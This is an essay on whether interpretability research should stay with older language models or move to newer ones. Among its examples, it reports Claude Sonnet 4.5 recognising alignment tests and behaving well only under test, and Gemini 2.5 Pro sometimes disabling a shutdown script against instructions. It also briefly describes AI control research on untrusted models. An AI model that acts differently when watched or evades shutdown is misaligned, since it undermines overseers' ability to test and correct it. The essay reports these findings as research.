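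These results make it plausible that authors now receive more requests to test additional models, partly because reviewers get help from language models. But neither study counts requests for newer models, which is the relevant number here. ICLR's reviews are public on the OpenReview website, so anyone can look for examples in the reviews of interpretability papers. Finding a few would prove that reviewers make such requests. To estimate how common they are, someone could take the criticisms that Gusev has extracted and published, pick out those that name a model, and separate requests for a newer model from requests for a larger one or one from a different family. They could also record whether the authors complied and whether their scores changed.

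Even a perfect count would miss the authors who switched to a newer model in advance. An experiment could get around this by giving two groups of reviewers the same paper with the same results, attributed to a 2023 model in one version and a 2026 model in the other. If the second version scored higher, the difference would measure how much reviewers reward a newer model for its novelty alone. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its own review process, so the idea is plausible, although the organisers would have to ensure that the doctored paper didn't affect any real decision.

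### The case for studying models after their successors arrive

Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for Model Science* that this incentive is a mistake. They say interest in a model's behaviour drops sharply once another model beats it on a leaderboard, even if many people still use it. They blame the field's reliance on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A record score is still the main sign of progress, so researchers gain more from building the next model than from understanding the last one. Once models master a benchmark, the field replaces it, and what people learned about scoring well on it loses its value.

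Biecek and colleagues contrast this with the discovery of induction heads, which they credit to work on GPT-2. They say that induction heads are still relevant to understanding GPT-4, unlike the benchmarks GPT-2 mastered in 2019. But they cite no experiment on GPT-4, a closed model, so the example is weaker than it sounds. Their better argument comes from neuroscience. Brenda Milner studied one patient, H.M., for over fifty years, and the case revealed the hippocampus's role in forming memories. Averages over many patients with different injuries could have hidden this. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases mostly suggest hypotheses, and that researchers need group studies to find out how general those hypotheses are.

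Biecek and colleagues offer no data for the sharp drop in interest, and the record in applied research is mixed. Gringras and Salahshoor found that GPT-4 was still the most common choice in applied work long after better models were available. Biecek and colleagues could fairly reply that using GPT-4 for a medical quiz isn't the same as studying how it works. If they are right about the drop, researchers stop studying some models while findings about them would still be useful, at least for models that still have millions of users.

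They propose several remedies:

- Researchers should publish deep studies of single, influential models as contributions in their own right, and conferences should add model analysis as a submission category.
- Reviewers should judge such studies by the rigour of the analysis, the reliability of the evidence and how far the findings transfer to other models.
- Conferences should create venues that bring together people who test, explain, control and adapt models, who now mostly publish separately.
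- Funders should pay for lasting catalogues of models and findings. One possible form is a site like Wikipedia, where each entry records one finding about one version of a model.

The submission category looks the most useful for countering the pressure to switch models. NeurIPS introduced a similar system in 2026, letting authors label a paper as theory, a negative result or one of three other types, and giving reviewers guidance for each. None of the five types specifically covers studies of a single model, so such a paper would probably go under "general". But a label alone may not be enough. If reviewers judge a study by how far its findings transfer, they have good reason to ask for results on another model, and many will think of the newest one.

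Biecek and colleagues answer the objection that benchmarks have driven real progress by saying that benchmarks are necessary but can't show why a model succeeds or how it will behave in use. In response to the objection that verification and interpretability already have their own conferences, they say that people who study vision models often don't know who is doing the closest work on language models. They also argue against the view that extensive testing can make models safe enough without anyone understanding them. Testers can check only the situations they think of, they say, and a model might pass because it has learned to recognise a test. They concede that merging the communities too early could do harm, and say they want shared venues and vocabulary without a merger.

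They don't address the objection a reviewer of an older-model paper is most likely to have, which is that the findings will no longer matter by the time anyone reads them.

### When it is fair to ask for a newer model

That objection is strong for some kinds of result. In the March 2026 blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter asks why anyone should care whether an obsolete version of GPT beats an obsolete version of Gemini. Papers on language processing are full of such comparisons, and the models are often out of date before publication. Many comparisons of prompts have the same problem, because a prompt that works slightly better than another with GPT-4o may not do so with GPT-5.4.

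Reiter still finds a weakness very interesting when several older models share it, because it may reflect a basic limit of the technology. His example is a randomized study in which members of the public role-played medical scenarios and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for advice. All three models did much better when they received the written scenario directly than when people described it to them. The models had the medical knowledge, but something went wrong in the conversation. The finding is useful even though all three models now have successors. Newer models may have overcome the problem, but Reiter insists that anyone who claims this must show it with data.

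Most findings about circuits, such as an explanation of how GPT-2 Small picks out the right name in a sentence, stay true when a better model comes out. A paper that ranks two methods for finding circuits by their scores on GPT-2 Small is more likely to become less useful, because its readers want to know which method to use on their own models, and the ranking may be different there.

A reasonable test for reviewers is to ask what would happen to the paper if the result failed on the newer model. If the authors claim only that GPT-2 Small contains a certain circuit, the paper would be unaffected, and a request to try the newer model belongs among the suggestions. If they claim that language models in general work this way, they would have to withdraw the claim, so the reviewer is right to ask, as R2 implies. The request is also fair if the authors say their method will help control the systems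 people use today, or if they study a behaviour that the older model hardly shows.

To test a general claim, researchers need models that differ in ways likely to matter, so the newest model may be the wrong one to ask for. Given the findings of *Architecture, Not Scale*, a reviewer who doubts that a GPT-2 result is general should ask for a test on a model with a different attention design. A model from 2024 may do as well as one released last month, and it will probably take less work to test because other people will already have adapted the tools.

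Authors can avoid the extra experiments by narrowing the claim from language models in general to, say, GPT-2 Small, so that the evidence they have is enough. But the narrower paper is less exciting, and reviewers who follow their instructions can mark it down for significance. Rules against unnecessary experiments don't prevent this. A submission category for studies of single models might help, if venues told reviewers that a narrow claim about a widely used or well-studied model can be significant in itself.

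## Relevance to frontier laboratories

A few companies train the most capable AI models and decide when to release them. Safety researchers who hope to influence those decisions have a reason to study the companies' current work, regardless of what reviewers think. If findings about older models are no longer much use to the companies or anyone else, that would explain why researchers leave those models, and little of value would be lost when they do.

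### What the laboratories ask for

In a December 2025 post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now starts from practical safety problems. It urges other researchers, in universities as well as companies, to do the same. It wants each project to have a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards a goal for future ones. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it.

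The team thinks researchers who are still exploring should choose a setting where they are likely to find important things. It suggests reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and real cases of deception in deployed models. It leaves out toy models and tiny language models, such as GPT-2 Small, because a researcher could too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team says projects on such models can still be great, but it holds them to a higher standard.

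The team also values being early. It says that less explored settings are more interesting, and that the first researchers to investigate a new capability properly have a big advantage. It cites this as one reason for the success of Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, whose members can study the internals of new frontier models before almost anyone else and read private records of their training. But this is an argument for studying unexplored models, which need not be new. Few people may have looked closely at an ordinary open-weight model from 2024, though it is less likely to do something nobody has seen before.

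Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave a related reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that real examples of dangers researchers had only hypothesised were starting to appear, and he wanted interpretability researchers to find out whether they were cause for concern. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, he again told researchers to base their work on tasks they can test on today's models.

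Some academics agree in part. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, told the field to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that show how a method works, but he had no success story in safety to cite. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding a circuit. Potts also advised the field to diversify away from safety, so his advice was not simply to follow the laboratories.

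Outsiders can be useful to a laboratory without studying its newest model. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind counts Redwood Research's work on AI control among the most useful outside research so far, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against you. Redwood distinguished untrusted models from trusted ones, which are usually weaker and can check the stronger models' work, and developed ways to evaluate such arrangements. Neither contribution is about a particular model, and the first gives laboratories a use for older models. Shah also said that his team now has more trouble getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation than finding the ideal approach. The same difficulty could easily keep a discovery about the latest model from being used.

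### Fellowships and funding

Many newcomers start in MATS, a programme that pairs them with established researchers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team describes several MATS projects that it supervised. One pair compared a reasoning model with its base model. Another looked for ways to control what a model learns from flawed training data, and a third found internal signals that show whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. People at the companies therefore help choose the problems on which some newcomers build their reputations. The team picked these projects to illustrate its advice, though, so they may not be typical of MATS.

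There is less evidence about money. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the insides of language models. One grew out of language-processing research and was publishing by 2016. The other came later, largely from AI safety, and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". The paper argues that the older group now has financial and social incentives to adopt the newer group's label.

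Changing a label is much easier than changing the model you study, so this doesn't show that funders turn down proposals about older models. To find out, someone could collect several years of funders' calls for proposals, note which ones are for work on current or frontier systems, and compare the models that successful and unsuccessful applicants proposed to study. The calls are public, but funders would have to share the rejected applications.

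### When companies withdraw older models

Researchers sometimes have to stop using a model because its developer retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the retirement dates of the company's models, after which requests to them fail. Anthropic has retired five of the models with a 2025 date in their names.

| Claude model | Date in its name | Retirement | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
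| Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

Two models from early 2024 lasted longer, Opus 3 for 22 months and Haiku 3 for 25. The dates apply to Anthropic's own platforms, and a model may remain available longer on Amazon's or Google's.

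A year is short by publishing standards. By Gabashvili's figures, a journal article that took the typical time at each stage would appear a little over fourteen months after the release of the newest model it covers. If that model were one of those in the table, readers could no longer use it to check the result, at least through Anthropic. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is enough time to save its answers to a long list of questions, but not to questions that nobody thinks of until later.

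Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, but acknowledges that there is "still a lot to be learned" about past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones. So Anthropic would rather use its computers for new models, even though it thinks the older ones are still worth studying. It could reverse that decision later because it is saving the weights, but outsiders can't use them in the meantime.

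Opus 3 is a partial exception. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says that researchers can apply for API access to the model and that it intends to grant access liberally. This lets researchers study the model's behaviour, but not its internals. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because so many people found it interesting to study, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

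OpenAI also regularly retires older models. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred it or needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, but that the API, which most researchers use, would not change for the time being. Since OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in response to customers, a model that only researchers want may not get the same extension.

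Withdrawals also distort counts of discoveries. If outsiders publish nothing about Opus 4.1 in 2027, that won't be evidence that little was left to find. Open-weight models don't have this problem, so anyone who wants others to be able to check a result in five years has a good reason to study one, even if it is further from the frontier.

### The case for moving on

Newer models do things that older ones don't, and some of these matter a great deal for safety. The DeepMind team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its release, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, misbehaviour reappeared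 in roughly 8% of cases.

The 8% figure is rough because interventions like this can have side effects. Several other patterns also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't bring out the bad behaviour. Still, the episode shows why some people must study the newest models. Anthropic had to decide whether to release this model, and its usual tests had stopped working, which nobody could have discovered by studying a model that can't tell when it is being tested.

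In a second example, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a task that GPT-2 Small couldn't attempt. They asked it to solve a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

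Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training an older model to show the behaviour they want to study. The DeepMind team notes that Hua and colleagues did this when they trained an open-weight model to show awareness of being tested. But a behaviour added deliberately may work differently from one that arose in ordinary training, and the DeepMind team doesn't list models trained this way among the places it recommends exploring.

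Changes in how models work also make some older methods harder to use. Many circuit studies explain how a network predicts a single word. A modern model may write thousands of words before it answers, choose each one partly at random, and use other software along the way, so an explanation of one word covers very little of what the model does. According to the DeepMind team, most existing interpretability techniques work poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act as agents.

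In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the GPT-4 period, one participant argues that an explanation could account for 90% of GPT-4's skill at predicting text and still miss everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-2 Small. Researchers often judge explanations by this percentage. Measured from a crude baseline, GPT-2 Small already has most of GPT-4's skill, because so much of ordinary text is easy to predict. By the participant's own rough numbers, an explanation that covered less than 98% would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5.

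The other main participant replied that the differences that matter for safety come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and a weaker model fails, not from GPT-4 being slightly better at everything. If that is right, researchers don't need to explain 98% of the model and can study those places directly. But they would need the stronger model to do it, so on this point both sides of the argument favour moving to newer models.

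### The case for staying

Older and smaller models are cheap to run, so researchers can attempt more with them. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott used a laptop to examine 36 small networks at 16 points in their training. Outside researchers couldn't do the same with a frontier model, whatever their budget, because the companies don't release snapshots from training.

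Each new finding about a model is also more useful when other people have studied the same model. For example, one study found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small lowers the chance that the model will repeat an earlier word. This description accounted for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, while a more specific version accounted for only 30–40%. A separate group studying how GPT-2 Small handles false statements also identified this head and found that strengthening it made the model less likely to repeat them.

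A model also stays relevant as long as people use it. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, but anyone can still build a product on it, and a flaw in the model may be present in all of those products. Claude Opus 4.1 is a year newer, but Anthropic stopped offering it in August 2026. Finding a flaw in Opus 4.1 would protect hardly anyone, unless newer models shared it. A closed model that was recently at the frontier can therefore lose relevance sooner than an older open-weight one.

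In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that choosing research by its likely usefulness steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. The reader points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader answers that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The disagreement matters here because a researcher who wants to know how neural networks work in general can often start with whichever network is easiest to study, while someone who wants to fix a problem in Claude cannot.

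### What it means for a finding to transfer

Both cases depend on *transfer*, which is whether a finding or method established on one model holds for another. Trott proposes five ways in which two models could have "the same" circuit.

| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both have heads that look back at the previous word |
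| Developmental | The components appear at a similar point in training | The heads form after about 2 billion words |
| Positional | The components are in similar places | The heads are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | The components connect to others in similar ways | The heads pass information to induction heads |
| Configurational | The components have a similar geometry | The heads occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

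Trott considers the functional match the minimum and the others useful extras. A researcher who looks at head 7 in layer 10 of another model will probably find nothing of interest, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A head elsewhere in that model may still do the same job. The finding would then transfer, but the researcher would have to search for the head again.

Trott tested the idea on some of the simplest known attention heads, which attend to the previous word. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting points. For every head, he measured the average share of each word's attention that went to the previous word across ten English stories.

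The heads formed at nearly the same time in every network, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion words and word fragments used in training. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads attended to the previous word. In larger networks, the heads formed slightly earlier and attended to the previous word more strongly. But they did not consistently form in the same place, even in networks that differed only in their starting point.

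This is an easy test because the networks all have the same basic design and training data, and the largest is a small fraction of the size of a modern model. Trott measured the heads' attention patterns but not their effect on the model's predictions. He presents the test as a lower bound, since there would be little hope of general knowledge about circuits if findings didn't transfer even here.

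It matters a great deal whether findings about one model transfer to others. Trott quotes a 2020 paper in which Olah and colleagues wrote that, if most circuits were specific to one model, researchers would have to focus on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

One objection is that software may soon find circuits automatically, so researchers could analyse each new model from scratch and wouldn't need findings to transfer. Trott answers that they would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences between models. That is a good defence of the theory, but automatic analysis would still weaken one reason for staying with an older model, because researchers could reproduce years of accumulated findings more quickly in a new one.

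### The same experiment on three models

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) is a harder test because it goes from GPT-2 Small to a model five years newer. The original study, by Ortu and colleagues in 2024, looked at what happens when a model reads a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then has to complete the same sentence. The model can either recall the truth and answer "Apple" or copy what it read and answer "Google". Ortu and colleagues concluded that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome, mainly by encouraging or suppressing the copying.

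A group at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work on the original two models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, and the main findings held up. GPT-2 Small gave the true answer to 5% of the prompts. When the group multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by five, this rose to 46%. One of these was head 7 in layer 10. The group also found specialised heads in Pythia, in somewhat larger numbers. It didn't find good support for the original claim that the models store the true answer at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone".

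In Llama 3.1 8B, recall and copying still compete, but the rest of the explanation largely fails. Only one head clearly favoured copying. Neither switching it off nor strengthening the two heads that most favoured the truth had much effect, and the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The group could detect almost nothing relevant in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final signal appeared abruptly in the last layer.

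There are two plausible explanations. Llama may spread the work over many heads, so that no small group of them is decisive, or decisive heads may exist and the method may have missed them. The Amsterdam group used the *logit lens*, which reads off what a model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. Other researchers have found this unreliable in some larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* gives a separate reason to suspect the method, because it found that circuits were concentrated in very few heads in models with grouped-query attention, which Llama 3.1 8B has, though that may not be true of every task. The Amsterdam group suggests trying newer tools, which could settle the matter.

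The finding didn't always transfer even within GPT-2 Small. When the Amsterdam researchers rephrased the second sentence as a question, the model gave the true answer about half the time with no change to its heads. The result also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and these often revealed the answer, as with a question about who makes "Microsoft Office". After the same change to the two heads, the model gave the true answer more often than the false one in only three subject areas, including those two. In all the others, it still mostly copied the false answer.

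So the age of GPT-2 doesn't fully explain the failure in Llama. Part of the original result depended on the wording and subject of the prompts, and a researcher could have discovered this using only GPT-2 Small. The experiments also needed little compute. The final results for all three models took 57 hours on a single graphics processor, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

### Older methods in newer models

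Methods can transfer between models even when particular circuits don't. Lindsey's team changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour with a *steering vector*, which is the difference between a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts. Adding or subtracting this vector while the model runs pushes the model towards or away from whatever distinguishes the prompts. The most effective vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts.

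Saphra and Wiegreffe cite papers on steering vectors from 2022 and 2023, and trace the idea back to research on word meanings from 2013. Researchers therefore worked out the method on models at least two years older than Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, which are newer and much more elaborate, didn't beat steering vectors despite all the field's work on them. Potts had been looking for a case in which interpretability helped with safety, and this one came only weeks later, thanks to the simpler method.

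A finding can also transfer only in part. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discuss induction heads, which Biecek and colleagues consider relevant to GPT-4. Researchers have found heads that behave like induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But one participant guesses that a simple program doing only what the standard explanation describes would recover perhaps 10–20% of what such heads contribute, and another, judging by related experiments, thinks this is about right. If they are correct, the standard explanation leaves out most of what the heads do, even though the basic function appears in many models.

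New behaviour sometimes relies on abilities that older kinds of model already have. MATS researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that they differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. Given the word "Wait", the base model could reconsider quite well too. The researchers then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The reasoning model seems to have learned mainly when to use an ability that the base model already had. Researchers could therefore study the base model to learn how that ability works, but would need the reasoning model to learn what triggers it.

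### Choosing a model for many people to study

None of the models in the table below meets all the conditions that Sharkey and colleagues set for a fixed target.

| Condition | GPT-2 Small | Pythia | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is cheap to run | Yes | Yes, in small sizes | Fairly | No |
| Others can repeat the training on the same data | No | Yes | No | No |
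| There are versions from different random starts | Five near-copies | Nine for each of four small sizes | No | No |
| It resembles the systems people use | Barely | Barely | Somewhat | Yes |

The last condition conflicts with the others, because the models outsiders can study most thoroughly are the least like the systems people worry about. Sonnet 4.5 meets only the last condition. Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on small models may fail elsewhere. The Amsterdam group's trouble with Llama may be an example, if the method was at fault.

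A developer could avoid the conflict by publishing a fairly capable model along with its training data, training snapshots and a few versions trained from other starting points. Trott mentions OLMo 2, an open model family newer than Pythia, as another option for studies of this kind. However, training several versions of a large model is expensive, and a company gains little from it. A funder could pay for it, which would help outside researchers more than a year's access to another closed model.

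### How much of the pull is justified

The laboratories are right that some questions can be answered only with recent models. If a behaviour first appears in a new model, researchers have to study it there, and a company about to release a model needs to know about that model. Company staff have to do much of this work, because only they have the weights before release. The DeepMind team expects that many readers won't have the advantages that let Lindsey's team explore so freely. An outsider who chooses the same model as the company researchers gets only a small part of their access, and may lose even that after a year.

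Outsiders who want to work on a model's internals therefore have a much better case for moving to a recent open-weight model than to the latest closed one. The case is strongest for those developing methods. They can build and debug a method on GPT-2 Small, but they should try it on a more modern model before recommending it to a laboratory. The Amsterdam group's experience suggests that this takes only days.

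Lost relevance is a good explanation for some of the work researchers have dropped. Few people need another comparison of prompts for a chatbot that no longer exists. But the DeepMind team says that insights from a model far from future systems are mostly useful as evidence about which methods work. The same is true of today's frontier models if the systems that matter most are still to come. Most facts about Sonnet 4.5 will go out of date, as facts about GPT-2 did, but the method that exposed its behaviour in tests will probably outlast them. Whether a somewhat older model is good enough for developing such methods depends on how well they transfer, which researchers can check by experiment but can't judge from the model's release date.

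Being first is a weaker reason to move. The first researchers to study a new model may make several easy discoveries and build a reputation. But if everyone leaves for the next model once the easy discoveries are gone, nobody does the slower work of checking them, finding out how far they apply and explaining what they leave out. The Amsterdam group found problems with the wording and subjects of the prompts only because it went back to models that others had already studied.

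## Telling exhausted knowledge from abandoned attention

When researchers leave a model after making the easy discoveries, there may be very little left to learn from it, or a great deal. The number of papers about the model falls in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how much effort researchers were still putting in and what more effort would have produced.

### Effort and yield

Findings per year equal researcher-years multiplied by yield, and economists apply nearly the same equation to whole industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore contributing far less, which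 a graph of chip density alone would not show.

Chip density grew at a steady rate, and economists could estimate the number of researchers from companies' spending. But there is no similar count of the researchers studying an older AI model such as GPT-2 Small, so nobody can work out the yield per researcher.

Whether research is becoming less productive also depends on how ideas are counted. In the 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements and admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By that standard, a group that makes 40 findings about a model every year is becoming less productive, because 40 findings double the total in the second year but increase it by only half in the third. A plain count is more useful for deciding whether a model is still worth studying.

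### Three worlds with the same publication record

The following numbers are illustrative. Researchers make 40 findings about a model in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. At least three histories could explain that record. The last column shows what happens if effort then returns to 100 researcher-years and the yield continues its trend.

| World | Researcher-years in years 1, 2 and 3 | Yield in years 1, 2 and 3 | Findings in year 4 |
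|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 100, 50, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 40 |
| Mixed | 100, 71, 50 | 0.4, 0.28, 0.2 | 14 |

In World A (exhausted knowledge), a hundred people work on the model every year and find less and less. In World B (abandoned attention), three quarters of the people leave and the rest each find as much as before. Someone who sees only the papers can't tell these worlds apart, yet the same effort in year 4 produces eight times as many findings in B as in A.

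In the mixed world, effort and yield both halve by the third year, so findings fall to a quarter, from 40 to 10. Subtraction is a poor way to divide this fall between the two causes because the result depends on which you take first. If you start with effort, it accounts for 20 of the lost findings and yield for 10, but if you start with yield, the figures swap. Logarithms remove this dependence on order by turning the multiplication into addition. Since log 4 = log 2 + log 2, effort and yield each account for half of the fall on a log scale.

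### A model of running out

Software engineers and fisheries scientists use a simple equation for a stock that runs down as people search it. For research on one AI model, it is

dD/dt = kE(N − D).

Here D is the number of findings so far, N is the number that researchers could reach with current tools, and E is effort in researcher-years per year. The constant k is the share of the remaining findings that one researcher-year uncovers. Dividing the rate of new findings by E gives the yield, k(N − D), which falls in proportion to the number of findings left.

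World A fits this equation if N is 80 and k is about 0.007. At that rate, researchers uncover half of the remaining findings with every 100 researcher-years: 40 of the 80, then 20 of 40, then 10 of 20. Ten findings remain after three years, and researchers uncover five of them in the fourth. World B fits only if N is so large that 70 findings are a negligible fraction of it.

In this equation, the yield depends on how much work people have already done, not on the date. If everyone stops studying an AI model for ten years, the yield when they return is the same as when they left, so a model's age alone is no evidence that its findings are exhausted. The equation also fits Bloom and colleagues' suggestion that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, since more people get through the available findings sooner.

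Fisheries scientists estimate N by plotting the yield against the total catch so far and extending the line until it reaches zero. *Effectiveness of removals of the invasive lionfish* (Usseglio, Selwyn and colleagues, 2017) used this method at seven sites on a reef in Belize, where divers speared as many lionfish as they could on repeated dives. The estimated original population was 29 fish per 1,000 square metres at one site, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 33, and 25 at another, with a wider interval of 16 to 34. The method works perfectly in world A, where the yield is 0.4 before any findings, 0.2 after 40 and 0.1 after 60, so the line reaches zero at 80.

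The method assumes that no fish swim in from elsewhere and all the fish are equally easy to catch. A fixed target meets the first condition better than a reef does, because its weights never change, but findings about it are not equally easy to make. Easy discoveries tend to come first. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Happens if Science Becomes a Low Yield Activity* (2011) describes how Samuel Arbesman found this pattern in mammals, chemical elements and planets, where scientists discovered the larger ones first.

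This can badly mislead anyone who extends the line. Suppose a model has 60 easy findings and 500 hard ones, and every 100 researcher-years of work uncover half of the remaining easy ones and 2% of the remaining hard ones. At 100 researcher-years per year, the first three years bring about 40, 25 and 17 findings. The straight-line method would then put the total at about 110, when it is 560. Researchers who saw the yield fall and concluded that little was left would be wrong, because the same effort would still produce about eight findings in year 12.

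### What a new tool changes

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, argues that every level of technology reaches "discovery saturation", after which substantial progress requires better instruments. He borrows the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh. The fisherman never catches smaller fish, so anyone who studies only his catch will get the wrong idea of life in the sea.

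In the depletion equation, better tools increase N. Suppose that at the end of the third year in world A, someone invents a tool that brings another 120 findings within reach. N rises from 80 to 200, and the number still to find rises from 10 to 130. Researchers then make 65 findings in the fourth year instead of 5. Exhaustion is therefore always relative to a set of tools, and anyone who claims that there is nothing left to learn from a model should specify which tools people have tried.

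Some tools help people find the same things faster, which raises k but not N. A tool that doubled k in world A would bring seven or eight findings in the fourth year and leave fewer for the fifth. Barez and colleagues list both kinds of improvement among the active areas of interpretability research. Better units for describing a network's activity could raise N, while more efficient ways of finding circuits would mainly raise k. Either could cause a burst of papers about an older model, so it matters whether people could eventually have made the new findings with the old tools.

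### Whether there is a limit

The number of facts to discover, N, may not be fixed. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) compares models of testing in which a program has a finite number of faults with models in which the supply never runs out, because fixing one fault can introduce another. That reason doesn't apply to a frozen AI model, which nobody repairs. But Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of security flaw, and Spring finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. Facts about a large network may be just as plentiful, since researchers can always ask about another behaviour.

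Even an endless supply of findings doesn't guarantee a good yield. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a power law to describe fuzzing, in which a computer feeds altered inputs to a program until something breaks. Under a power law, the rate of discovery falls sharply at first and then more and more gently. A simple power law gives 40, 20, 13 and 10 findings over the first four years, compared with 40, 20, 10 and 5 in world A. In the tenth year, it still gives four findings, while world A gives less than a tenth of one. Yet over the first three years the totals differ by only three findings, which could easily be luck.

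A curve that fits the record well won't settle the matter either. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) tested a procedure for inferring how many inflection points there are in the true curve behind a series of software failures. In 200 simulated histories of one type, the procedure gave a single answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Three or four years of papers about one AI model give even less reason to trust the shape of the curve.

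### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Other observations would be more informative than the number of papers.

| Observation | If little is left to find | If people stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of those still working on the model | Falls | Holds steady |
| New people using the old tools | Find almost nothing new | Find about as much as before |
| New people using a new tool | Can find much more than with the old tools | Do well, but would have done well without it |
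| Separate teams | Mostly make the same findings | Mostly make different findings |
| Behaviour still unexplained | Little, or only what current tools can't reach | A lot that current tools can reach |
| People whom a funder pays to stay | Soon run out of results | Keep finding things |

Each of these can mislead, and the yield is the hardest to interpret.

### Problems with measuring the yield

Measuring research effort first requires deciding whose effort counts. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess software, where the input could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. For GPT-2 Small, it could be only the people looking for circuits, or also those who maintain the tools. Erdil and colleagues report that economists often can't find any measure of research effort that explains progress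 significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Researchers are unlikely to find one using a few years of data about one AI model.

Improving tools can hide a decline. Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022), in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, studied ninety years of lobster fishing in Norway. Based on catch rates uncorrected for better traps, lobsters appeared to have become 8% more abundant between 1980 and 2019. But when the researchers fished with old and new kinds of trap, the oldest kind caught an average of 0.22 lobsters per haul and the newest 0.88. Correcting for this difference turned the 8% rise into a 57% fall. Researchers who study GPT-2 Small with the latest software could likewise keep producing findings at a steady rate while the supply of findings within reach shrinks. Having some people use the old tools on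 the same questions would reveal the decline.

The yield may also hold steady because searching is only a small part of the work. *Joint estimation of crown of thorns (Acanthaster planci) densities*, a study of starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, notes that catch rates can stay high in a shrinking population when divers spend most of their time killing the animals instead of looking for them. An interpretability researcher might take a week to find a circuit and a year to check it. If the next circuit took a month to find, the yield would barely change, even though the search took four times as long.

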